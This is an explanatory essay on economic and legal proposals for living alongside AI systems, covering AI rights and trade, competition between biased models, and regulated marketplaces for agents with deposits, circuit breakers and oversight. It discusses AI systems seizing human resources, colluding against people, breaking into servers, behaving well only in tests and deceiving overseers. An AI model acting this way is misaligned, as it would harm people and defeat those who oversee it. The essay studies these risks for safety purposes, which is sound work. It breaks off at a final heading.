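Even with trade, war remains a possible equilibrium, because if one side is going to attack, the other does better by fighting back. An AI system has to judge how likely people are to stay peaceful. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, the system has to be 99.9 per cent sure of peace before it should trade. At 6,000 it has to be more than 50 per cent sure, and at 14,000 just over 10 per cent is enough. This is partly why Salib and Goldstein want the rights in law. A public commitment lets each side know what the other intends to do, even if it doesn't change what either would gain.

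Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to own property and to sue, because contracts would be worth little to a system whose owner could take its earnings or threaten to destroy it. They would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, because any of these could upset the balance of power or hide a change in it. They also point out that an AI system with property has something to lose, so fines could deter it and a court could enforce duties against it.

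They cite some evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence is encouraging but mixed, and it may not apply to AI systems because it is all about people, who can't copy themselves or double their abilities in a year.

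### What an hour of human work is worth

For trade to continue, people must have something that AI systems want to buy. Once AI systems own the resources they want, people will have only their labour to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could preserve the value of human labour even after AI systems become better at every task. A producer has a comparative advantage in something if it gives up less than others do to make it.

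Suppose an AI system can use one unit of computing capacity to make 100 reports or provide 10 units of care, such as looking after a patient or a server. A person can make one report or provide one unit of care in an hour. The AI system is better at both, but it gives up 10 reports for each unit of care it provides, while the person gives up only one. If the person provides a unit of care in exchange for five reports, the AI system saves a tenth of a unit of computing capacity. It uses this to make 10 more reports, gives five to the person and keeps five. The person ends the hour with five reports instead of one. Since the AI system would trade up to 10 reports for a unit of care, an hour of human work can earn up to 10 reports.

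This doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an hour's food and shelter cost as much as 12 reports, the person can't live on this work even at the highest price the AI system would pay. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan suggested that wages could fall below subsistence, and Salib agreed. Salib also agreed that trade might fail because a task was too hard to explain to a person. Filan's example was a cleaner who has to know which parts of a delicate server rack to touch, and with which broom.

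Instead of trading, the AI system could take the land and energy that sustain the person for that hour, which might be enough to run one unit of computing capacity. It would then gain 100 reports. Trading would gain it at most nine, because the person won't sell a unit of care for less than one report. The AI system therefore does better by taking the resources, unless it would lose more than 91 reports in the conflict.

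An hour of human care saves the AI system a tenth of a unit of computing capacity. If the resources that sustain the person could run more than a tenth of a unit, they are worth more to the AI system than the person's work, even if that work is free. Making the AI system ten times better at reports does not change this, because the capacity it saves and the capacity it could seize both become ten times as valuable. Making it ten times better at care worsens the person's position, because an hour of human care then saves only a hundredth of a unit.

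Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI system limited by energy will have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They are more hopeful if chips are the limit, because people don't need specialised chips to live. An AI system with the goal of finding prime numbers might then hire people to maintain its servers, pay them in energy or vaccine formulas, and keep its chips for finding primes. But this trade works only while the AI system can't turn the energy, land and minerals that people use into more chips, which is more plausible over a year than over several decades.

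Trade may not last that long if both sides can see that it will end. In the last round, neither side has future trade to protect, so both attack. Knowing this, they have no reason to wait in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the present. Filan suggested that AI systems would bring about such an end by improving much faster than people. Salib answered that it is hard to judge how far ahead they would have to be before conflict benefited them more than trade. He thinks the two sides will keep trading if neither can tell when trade will stop being worthwhile. In the meantime, people could make an AI system's rights conditional on accepting rules that slow further AI development.

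### Would AI systems respect human property?

Hanson's pensioners don't need to work, so his argument can hold even if human labour ends. But it requires AI systems to apply the same law to people as to one another. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that AI systems would do this. They make their case in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

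Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. People have to obey decisions that the mice make by running over a board with options written on it. Nobody could say when this arrangement would collapse, but Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that people would end up with nearly all the power. They likewise expect that if the law said people owned almost everything and much more capable AI systems owned very little, the AI systems would end up with nearly all the power.

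Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system could take human property without harming its reputation among other AI systems, just as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he would steal from his neighbours. AI systems could agree to respect one another's property and exclude people, who could put up little resistance. The systems might be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build another AI system to look after their shared interests. People could not take part in such deals because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one.

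Hanson replies in Quillette that a successful seizure of property invites more. Working adults could kill retired people and take their savings, but whoever organised this would have reason to fear becoming the next target. He says that even the most powerful organisations usually seek broad support and some assurance of peace afterwards.

Guive develops this into a fuller reply in *The case for AI property rights*. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take everything in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion, and Alaska could not stop them. Guive thinks they don't mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, and people would stop working and investing. Russia's economy collapsed when the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops between 1918 and 1921. On this view, AI systems would protect human property to protect their own, even if people had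 no work to offer and no means of fighting back.

The Soviet example is weaker than it looks because the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the economy needed. Taking property from people who no longer worked would reduce output only if AI systems then feared for their own property. That would depend on the rule they thought was being applied. If the stronger may take from the weaker, an older AI system has good reason to fear a newer one. AI systems have no need to worry if the rule is that only they may own property, which is the rule the example of the farmer and the hen suggests.

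Guive expects that rule to be hard to establish if AI systems join the economy gradually. People and AI systems would work in the same organisations under the same law, so a conflict might just as easily be between two mixed groups as between AI systems and people. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his property. Denying AI systems any rights would make the division between AI systems and people more obvious, much as slavery gave slaves a common enemy.

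Guive's historical examples are mixed. Some royal houses in India kept their lands under British rule until 1948. In Tasmania, however, Europeans killed much of the long-isolated population and sent the survivors to a penal colony. The United States drove the Cherokees off their land despite its treaties with them. Guive argues that this was a mistake even in selfish terms, because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate. But the settlers kept respecting one another's property, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

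Salib answers that taking property by force is expensive. In the interview with Filan, he said that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources, but that buying its coffee costs less than a war. This reasoning doesn't depend entirely on trade. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40 per cent of the total to each side, and both would prefer a settlement that gave them more.

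The same calculation shows that peace could leave people with very little. If AI systems had a 95 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth 76 per cent of the total to them and 4 per cent to people. Both sides would then prefer to war any peace that gave people between 4 and 24 per cent. If AI systems could win without destroying anything or taking any risk, peace would offer no gain over war for the two sides to bargain over.

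The fear of further seizures also depends on how well AI systems can coordinate. If they could reliably check one another's intentions, they could agree to take human property and then stop. Guive doubts they could do this, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and any system they built together to enforce the agreement might contain a hidden back door.

Even if AI systems respected the law, it would protect only people who owned something. Hanson distinguishes people who own AI systems, or the hardware, energy and land those systems need, from everyone else. Almost everyone today is in the second group, and if AI suddenly took most jobs, many of them could starve without anyone breaking a law. In Quillette, he proposes insurance that would pay out if such sudden job losses occurred, funded by a worldwide portfolio of assets that AI makes more valuable. People, or benefactors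 acting for them, would have to buy it while they still had the money.

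## The argument that rival AI models correct one another

Hanson, and Salib and Goldstein, want law and trade to let people live safely alongside AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, try to use those differences. They study a user who consults several AI models, all of them misaligned, and ask when competition gives the user advice as good as a perfectly aligned model's.

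The main example is a doctor who consults diagnostic models that drug companies sponsor. Each model prefers better treatments, other things being equal, but it also favours its sponsor's drugs, so the doctor can't fully trust any of them. But each drug has only one maker, so if every maker sponsors a model, the biases cancel out on average.

In the formal version, the user must choose an action without knowing all the facts that determine which action is best, and the models have access to more of these facts. Each developer cares about what the user does, and first fixes how its model will answer at any point in any conversation. The user sees how the models behave, questions them and then acts. Collina and colleagues compare the user's result in every equilibrium among the developers to the result that a single, perfectly aligned model with the same information could have achieved.

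### When opposite biases cancel

Suppose drug A is worth 0.6 to a patient and drug B is worth 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. One model estimates A at 0.4 and B at 0.7, so it ranks the wrong drug higher. Another estimates A at 0.8 and B at 0.3, so it ranks the right drug higher but exaggerates the difference. The average of the two estimates is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, which are the true values.

The general condition is that some weighted average of the models' aims comes close to the user's interests. For every action a and every state of the world y,

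|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Here u is the value to the user, U₁ to Uₖ are the values to the k models, and c is a constant. The weights w₁ to wₖ are zero or positive and add up to 1, and ε is the largest error in the fit. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of the models' aims, so the condition means that the user's interests lie in or near this hull.

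The doctor doesn't need to know the weights or calculate the average, because the developers' own interests give them reasons to reveal the better treatment. If the doctor is about to prescribe B, a change to A would leave the first developer 0.3 worse off and the second 0.5 better off, so the second has a reason to reveal that A is better. For a patient who needed B, the first developer could be the one with a reason to speak up.

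The proof generalises this. Suppose the user did worse in some equilibrium than with a perfectly aligned model. Any developer could then make the user better off by switching to behave as that aligned model would. Since the user's interests are a weighted average of the developers' interests, at least one developer would also gain from the switch. But no developer can gain by switching in an equilibrium, so this could not have been one. When the weighted average matches the user's interests only approximately, the user loses at most 2ε by the same reasoning.

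Suppose both models assign a value of 0.6 to A and 0.7 to B. Every weighted average of the models' values is then also 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, and adding a constant doesn't change which drug ranks higher. The closest fit is off by 0.1 for each drug, so the theorem guarantees the patient only 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which doesn't rule out prescribing B every time. Both developers want the doctor to prescribe B, and neither gains by revealing that A is better for the patient.

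A third model that valued A at 0.6 and B at 0.3 would solve this, because averaging it equally with either of the others gives 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. Adding one developer with a different bias can therefore help the user more than adding a hundred that share the existing bias.

### What each guarantee assumes

Collina and colleagues prove three guarantees, all of which require the convex-hull condition. One covers a doctor who questions every model, draws the correct conclusions and then picks the best action. This doctor loses at most 2ε compared with using an aligned model, provided that an aligned model could have led the doctor to the best action. That proviso holds, for example, if the conversation could convey all of the aligned model's information.

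Another guarantee covers a less rational doctor, who honestly reports in each round how good each drug seems and then is more likely to choose a drug that seems better, but doesn't always choose the best one. The probability of choosing a drug is proportional to e^(λμ), where μ is its estimated value and λ measures how reliably the doctor picks the best one. With n drugs, this unreliability lowers the average value of the doctor's choice by at most ln(n)/λ, or about 0.07 for two drugs and a λ of 10.

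This version also requires the doctor's information and the models' information to be substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less useful. It adds an error that shrinks as the conversation gets longer, but the proven rate is extremely slow. For two drugs and a λ of 10, the formula gives an error below 0.1 only after more than 10²⁴ rounds of conversation. The error may shrink much faster in real conversations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

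The last guarantee covers a user who tests all the models, picks the most helpful one and uses only that, as a hospital might sign a contract with one supplier after a trial. The user again loses at most 2ε, and the proof needs no further assumption about how much an aligned model could teach the user. The proof does assume that developers still care what the hospital prescribes after they lose the contract. This is realistic for drug companies, but less realistic for a developer that earns only subscription fees.

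Hearing from several biased sources isn't enough if they ignore one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who knows that two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gains 2 from a correct verdict and 1 from a wrong one. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, and their gains add up to the judge's.

If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict by default. The defence lawyer describes every innocent client as innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, the largest share at which the judge will still acquit. The judge's average payoff is 5/3 instead of 2, no better than from convicting everyone. A prosecutor who took the defence lawyer into account would have a reason to reveal who was guilty.

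The courtroom resembles AI safety via debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems take turns arguing about a claim, and a person picks the winner. The hope is that honesty will be the winning strategy because lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers have since studied the problems on which an honest debater with limited computing power can win when the judge answers only a limited number of questions. Collina and colleagues extend the idea to many models that try to influence a decision rather than win an argument, and that may share some goals. The designer of a debate makes the two systems opponents by rewarding only the winner, whereas models in a market oppose each other only where their developers' aims differ. In either setting, a false claim can survive if nobody is both able and willing to refute it.

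### Do real models span the user's interests?

Collina and colleagues tested the convex-hull condition on several datasets. In one experiment, the language model GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, using a prompt to judge them like an everyday person with common sense. These scores stood in for the user's values. To imitate 100 imperfect attempts at alignment, the larger GPT-4.1 reworded the prompt 100 times, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the scenarios again with each variant. The researchers used some of the scenarios to choose weights for averaging the variants' scores, then tested those weights on the rest. With all 100 variants available, the best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single variant.

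They repeated the test on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, using people's average rating of each film as the user's values. The best weighted average of 100 prompt variants reduced the error by about 71 per cent, or 75 per cent when the weights didn't have to add up to 1. A simple average did worse than the best single variant, so the choice of weights matters.

The variants in these tests came from one model and most differed only in wording, so the tests provide little evidence about developers with different commercial interests. Prompts that told the model to judge as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films gave similar results, but they used the same underlying model.

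OpinionQA is closer to a real market. It contains answers to Pew Research surveys from Americans and from nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen people in each survey, the best combination of models matched their answers more closely than the best single model did, and the match generally improved as the researchers added models.

These results show that combinations of models fit people's values better than single models, but not that the fit is good enough for the theorem. The theorem depends on the largest error for any action in any state, while the experiments measure the average error. The average error can be small even if the fit is very bad for a few important decisions.

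Collina and colleagues also calculate how many models would be enough if every developer tried to match the user's interests but erred at random. With two drugs and two kinds of patient, their formula gives 254 models for a 95 per cent chance that a simple average is within 0.1 of the user's interests for every combination of drug and patient. A better-weighted average might need fewer models. But no market has 254 leading developers, and the formula also assumes that developers' errors are independent.

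A final experiment simulated the market in which the user picks one model, with up to six developers. Each developer began with the advice policy that suited it best, and the user picked the most helpful one. The losing developers then took turns offering policies that both they and the user preferred, until none could. The user's result never fell below the theoretical minimum and was often well above it. In most cases, adding a second developer significantly improved the result. Because the simulated developers could calculate their best policies exactly, the experiment is more a check on the mathematics than evidence about how companies behave.

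### Why personalised models help when users differ

Real users want different things. A sequel by four of the same researchers, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), finds that the result can then depend on whether developers may give each user a different model.

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can treat each user differently, so developers can compete for each user separately. The sequel assumes that each developer's aims divide into a separate part for each user, and that each user's interests are close to a weighted combination of those parts. Under these assumptions, each user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as they would with a perfectly aligned model that has only the information those developers share.

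Competition can fail to inform users when anyone can download the models, because each model then behaves the same way towards everyone. Suppose two patients will each choose the right treatment if a model informs them and no treatment otherwise. One developer gains 1/3 if the first patient chooses the right treatment and 2/3 if the second chooses none. The other developer has the same preferences with the patients reversed. A public model that informs one patient also informs the other, which leaves each developer with 1/3. If both models reveal nothing, each developer gets 2/3, so neither has a reason to inform the patients.

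With personalised models, each developer can inform the patient it wants to inform without telling the other patient. Both patients learn the truth, and the developers get 1/3 each. Both developers would have done better by staying silent, so they would have a motive to collude.

Public models can serve everyone under a stricter condition, in which each developer's aims are a weighted combination of the users' interests and its model can reveal everything it knows. Each user can then lose at most 2ε divided by the largest weight any developer gives that user. When the researchers treated demographic groups in OpinionQA as users, even the best single model gave one group a weight of only about 1/7. With that weight, an ε of 0.05 would allow a loss of up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two models greatly improved the coverage.

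### Mistakes that different models share

Competition can't correct a bias that every model has. Several recent studies measure how often different models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so human test-takers would probably also agree more often than chance. Kim and colleagues found, however, that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern among AI agents in financial markets, where two strong models from different companies behaved more alike than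 two weak models from the same company. If this pattern holds generally, using several developers' models will offer less protection as the models improve.

Shared errors can have large effects even when users choose their models separately. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but a good applicant whom one model underrated could not count on another firm's model to rate them higher.

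Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 already settled questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By a standard formula, n forecasters whose errors have correlation r are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so these three are worth about 1.2. However, the correlation also reflects bad luck, because an event nobody could have foreseen produces a similar error in every forecaster. The models are also several generations old.

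The size of the correlation depends heavily on the questions and the measure. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which is lower than Spiro's figure for models from different companies. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found 0.43 between different companies' models, but on only 41 questions. Errors were positively correlated in each study, so a group of models may be less diverse than the number of developers suggests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly the models behave instead of counting developers.

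The theorem compares the user's result with the result from an aligned model that has the same information as its rivals. If no model has the information that drug A causes strokes, the aligned model would lack it too, so the patient could have a stroke even if the guarantee held in full. The guarantee itself can fail, however, if every model has the objective of getting the doctor to prescribe drug B.

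The error studies mostly measure models' wrong answers, not their aims. They still give reason to worry that models share aims, because similar data and training methods may also produce similar preferences. For example, if people rate confident answers highly, every developer that trains on such ratings may end up with a model that tries to sound confident.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that a model can affect the world only by influencing what the user does. This is reasonable for a chatbot that recommends drugs, but the software firm's coding agent can break into a server without persuading anyone. Another developer's model might discover the break-in if the firm asked it to check the logs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would discover it at all, or in time.

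Developers also have to commit to a fixed behaviour that the user knows. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that training is expensive and that a model's weights stay the same after release. They accept that the assumption will become less realistic as AI agents remember more and change over time.

Even if a model never changes, users can test only a sample of its behaviour. If a model gives bad advice on one question in 1,000, a trial of 200 questions has an 82 per cent chance of missing the fault. A model that could detect trials might behave well in them and badly in real use. The guarantees also apply only in equilibrium. Collina and colleagues note that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games, so real developers may never reach one.

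The user in the theorem may also have harmful aims. If a fraudster's aims lie within the convex hull of the models' aims, competition gives the fraudster help as good as a perfectly loyal model would provide. The victims have no say in which model the fraudster uses.

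## The proposal to build markets for AI agents with safety rules

Honest advice from a rival model may not stop a coding agent from breaking into a server. Some researchers instead propose that agents trade in marketplaces whose operators decide what the agents can do, what they must pay for, and which person or company is responsible for them. Competition would still set many prices, but within rules that people design for safety.

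### Computational markets in 1988

*Markets and Computation*, a 1988 paper by Miller and Drexler, gives an example relevant to runaway behaviour. Processors are often shared by giving every running program an equal turn, so with ten programs, each gets a tenth of the time. If one of them starts ten copies of itself, it and its copies get 11 turns out of 20, or 55 per cent, leaving 45 per cent for the other nine programs. Miller and Drexler proposed that programs should buy their turns, so that a program would gain from copying itself only if the copies earned more than they cost.

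A program would have no reason to buy turns if it could take them without paying. In the 1988 design, each program therefore has sole control over its own data and resources. It can contact another program only if it created that program, had access from the start, or received access from a program that already had it. These restrictions have to be in the lowest layer of the system, because any program running below them could ignore them. A marketplace for AI agents would have the same weakness if the agents could tamper with the computers that ran it.

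Miller and Drexler also considered how strangers could trust one another. A cheat can shed a bad reputation by taking a new name, so buyers should look for sellers with good reputations rather than try to avoid those with bad ones. A newcomer with no record could post a cash bond and lose it for poor work, if both sides trusted whoever held the bond and judged the work. Reputation services could buy from sellers under cover, as restaurant critics do, which would give sellers a reason to treat every customer well.

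Spencer Star had already found some evidence that simple software could trade. Star's auctions among programs with basic decision rules were about as efficient as laboratory auctions among people. But traders in such auctions cannot break into other people's servers, so the result is not evidence about safety.

### General intelligence as a network of agents

Two papers from Google DeepMind revisit markets for software, with safety as the aim. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. Such an economy can be planned or unplanned, and more or less permeable, depending on how easily events inside it affect the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect an unplanned and very permeable one unless someone intervenes. In effect, agents would simply join the existing economy.

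They suggest that lost jobs and wider inequality may be the greatest danger of a permeable economy, but they also worry about its speed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices suddenly collapsed, probably because automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could step in. A similar crash among AI agents could spread to the rest of the economy. One possible barrier is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. But permeability depends on what everyone does, so one cautious company can't reduce it much.

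*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to regulate the market as well as the agents in it. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single system that its developer can test.

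The proposal's example is a financial report. One agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse the trends. A fourth hands out these tasks and assembles the results. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. A business also has little reason to pay for the most powerful model when a cheap specialist is good enough.

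If this happened across thousands of agents, testing each agent separately might miss what the whole network can do. The change might also be sudden, for instance if someone released a much better agent for dividing up work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

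The patchwork is a hypothesis, and a single system might well become generally intelligent first. The case for market rules doesn't depend on which comes first, since several generally intelligent systems would also interact. A network could also be less varied than it looks, because its agents may be copies of one model. Tomašev and colleagues count this as an advantage because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes, but copies are also less likely to catch one another's mistakes.

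### Mechanisms that work through prices

Some of the proposed mechanisms leave an agent free to act but change what it gains or loses by acting. The clearest example in *Distributional AGI Safety* is a fee on redundant data. When one agent fills a shared database with summaries that repeat what is already there, searches become slower and less accurate for all the others, which is an externality. The operator therefore charges more for a new entry the more closely it resembles existing ones.

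The paper gives no fee levels, so suppose that a fully redundant entry costs other users 20 cents and a partly redundant one proportionally less. The operator charges a fee equal to this cost, so adding an entry that is 95 per cent redundant costs 19 cents, and adding one that is 10 per cent redundant costs 2 cents. An agent earns 5 cents per entry and can write 900 of the first kind and 100 of the second.

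Without the fee, the agent writes all 1,000 entries, earns $50 and costs the other users $173. With the fee, it would lose 14 cents on each redundant entry, so it writes only the 100 original ones. It earns $3 after paying the fee, and the cost to the other users falls to $2. The agent doesn't have to take into account who uses the database, as long as it tries to increase its earnings.

The fee has to be about right, though. If the operator charged a fifth as much, a redundant entry would cost 3.8 cents to add and still earn 5, so the agent would write all 1,000 entries as before. The agent might also reword old material until the operator's software rated it only 20 per cent redundant, then pay 4 cents under the original fee and profit from text that was no more useful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes desirable, and that other uses would need their own ways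 of estimating what information is worth.

The proposal also discusses a very small tax on every interaction between agents, modelled on taxes that economists have proposed for financial trades. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that settles a deal in 50 messages pays 5 cents, while one that sends a million messages to probe other agents for weaknesses pays $1,000. The tax discourages spam, but an honest task that needs a million messages is taxed as much as an attack of the same size, and an attacker who expects to gain $5,000 will still pay.

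Deposits target misconduct more directly. Before an agent takes on high-stakes work, its owner pays money into an account that neither side controls. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to an insurance pool or to whoever was harmed. If breaking the rules would gain the agent $5,000 and the overseer catches one offence in four, the deposit has to exceed $20,000 to make the offence unprofitable.

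Deposits also cost the owners of honest agents money. At 5 per cent interest, tying up $20,000 for a year costs an owner $1,000. If the overseer wrongly punishes one honest agent in 100 each year, owners lose another $200 on average. A more accurate overseer lowers both costs, because catching more offences allows smaller deposits. The scheme therefore relies heavily on the overseer, which other agents might try to deceive.

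*Virtual Agent Economies* describes digital certificates that a marketplace could sign when an agent completes a job. A later buyer could check the signature, but would have to trust the marketplace that issued the certificate. Agents with many good certificates could use their reputation to charge more, so they would risk losing more future income by cheating.

### Rules enforced from outside

Other mechanisms remove options from an agent altogether. A gated sandbox lets agents get outside data only through approved channels, and people check the agents' code, payments and messages before these take effect in the outside world. Each agent also registers a role, such as data analyst, which determines the tools and databases it can use.

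Every agent, including any created by another agent, would have a permanent digital identity tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. This rule supports the price mechanisms, since an agent that could return under a new name would lose little by forfeiting its reputation. A court could also use the identity to determine whom to pursue.

Circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity looks dangerous, for example when transactions suddenly multiply or one group of agents takes an unusual share of the computing capacity. The response has several levels. The operator's software might first use a price, charging the fastest agents more, or limit how often they can act. In the worst case, it would apply a rule instead of a price and pause everything except essential activity.

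Capability limits are meant to contain runaway behaviour. If an agent creates new agents too quickly, or its success on difficult tasks jumps, the market quarantines it and restricts its resources. In an emergency, the operator could disable the tools that agents use to modify themselves.

A limit on computing time may work where a higher price doesn't. The runaway coding agent, for example, starts with 100 hours of computing time and doubles its hours every week. If it can earn $8 from an hour that costs $4, raising the price to $6 slows it down but still leaves it a profit to spend on more hours. A limit of 1,000 hours stops it during the fourth week, however much it earns, provided it can't rent computing time elsewhere.

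Agents may learn where such limits are and stay just below them. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep some triggers secret and change them over time, much as auditors don't announce what they will check. *Virtual Agent Economies* also proposes several levels of oversight, in which AI overseers flag suspicious activity, automated judges can freeze accounts, and people decide the hardest or most serious cases.

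The DeepMind researchers don't think any single mechanism is enough. They combine market rules with safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and external law, including liability and insurance. This combination protects people only if the layers tend to fail for different reasons. If the agents, the overseers and the automated judges all run on similar models, a trick that works on one might work on all of them.

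Most of the protection in this design comes from rules rather than competition. The fee and the deposit are prices, but an operator sets and collects them, and agents can't avoid them by finding a cheaper seller. If such a marketplace proved safe, it would show that regulated markets can contain AI agents, but not that ordinary competition can.

### Krier's proposal for bargaining over harms

A marketplace operator would have to know how much harm each action does to set the right fee. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that the people affected set the price themselves, through AI agents that bargain for them. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*, but he wrote this essay in a personal capacity.

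The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could make a deal that left both better off than a ban or unlimited pollution would. They usually don't because of transaction costs, which are the time and money needed to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments impose one rule on everybody. Krier expects AI agents to make these costs far lower.

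In his main example, a delivery truck's agent plans a route and sees a "clean air fee" for entering a street. If using the street would save the truck $6, and each of the 20 households there would accept 20 cents to put up with the fumes, the agent pays them $4 in total and the truck drives through. If one family has a child with asthma and asks for $5, the total rises to $8.80 and the truck takes another route.

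Now suppose the truck has a right to use the street, and the households would have to pay it at least $6 to stay away. In the first case, they would pay up to $4, so the truck drives through. In the second, they would pay up to $8.80, so it takes the other route. The right determines who pays whom but doesn't change the truck's route.

That conclusion fails if the family with the asthmatic child can't afford $5. Krier accepts that wealth affects what people can bid, and that people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. He would start from the rights in existing law and let democratic politics decide whether to change them.

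One household could also block everyone else's deal by demanding an absurd sum. For disputes over things such as a new building, Krier suggests that neighbours form a club. Each neighbour privately states the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines these amounts into a single offer. He argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same payment and too high a demand could prevent the deal.

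The person whose demand sets the price can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose nine neighbours would accept $5,000 each and the tenth would accept $8,000. If everyone has to agree, the common price is $8,000. The tenth neighbour could claim to need $10,000 and gain $2,000, as long as the developer was willing to pay $100,000 in total. As a further safeguard, Krier proposes taxing people on the value they claim. At 1 per cent, someone who asked for $10 million would owe $100,000 a year, which makes large exaggerations expensive.

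Unequal agents are a more serious difficulty. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Richer people could buy better agents, use them to become richer, and then buy still better ones. Krier would give poorer people publicly funded agents, much as governments provide public defenders. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving each user the same amount of an agent currency to bid for shared resources, but concedes that a more skilled agent might still bid better and make more of what it won.

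A reader commenting on the essay on the Cosmos Institute website doubts that enforcement would work, because a powerful agent might trick the payment system and then bribe the official who investigated. For enforcement, Krier relies on automatic payments held by a third party, on reputation, and finally on courts. But these help only if the stronger agent can't get around them too through deception or corruption, and bargaining doesn't ensure that.

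Making bargaining easier can also create problems. Another reader expects it to lead to much more bargaining and new bottlenecks, and points out that suppliers may have better uses for their computing time than haggling with every customer. Some friction is also useful. When tailored job applications took effort to write, employers could tell from them that an applicant was interested, but AI now lets people send out hundreds.

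The proposal suits the delivery truck better than the server break-in. The truck is visible, its route is known in advance, and its operator wants to make a legal delivery. An agent that breaks into a server does so without negotiating with the owner. Krier excludes the most serious dangers from the proposal, such as someone who intends to release a pathogen. He says the state is responsible for preventing them and is also needed to enforce the bargains.

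### How agents performed in a test marketplace

Experiments can help show whether agents can bargain well for people. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants and building contractors.

A customer might want a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. The customer's agent searches a catalogue and messages several restaurants. The restaurants' agents describe the menu and propose orders, and the customer's agent accepts one and pays. At the start, the customer's agent has no information about which restaurants are suitable or what they charge, and the restaurants' agents have no information about the customer's budget. The researchers could therefore compare the value that customers received with the best possible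 result.

The leading models came close to this optimum, but only when search worked ideally. Results got much worse as the market grew. All the models also favoured the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

Competition may not reward good agents if customers' agents usually take the first offer, because a restaurant then gains more by answering sooner than by cooking better. A marketplace could collect all the proposals and deliver them together, though an agent might then favour whichever it read first. Newer models may have less of this bias, and it should be easier to correct than a hidden objective.

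Bansal and colleagues also examined how easily businesses could manipulate customers' agents, and found weaknesses across the models. All of these problems harm buyers. The experiments did not test whether deposits, taxes or circuit breakers would protect outsiders, so they leave the main safety claims of the DeepMind papers untested. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends small supervised trials, such as letting agents manage a university's energy use, before anyone relies on these mechanisms more widely.

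### The cost of safety and the need for a way out

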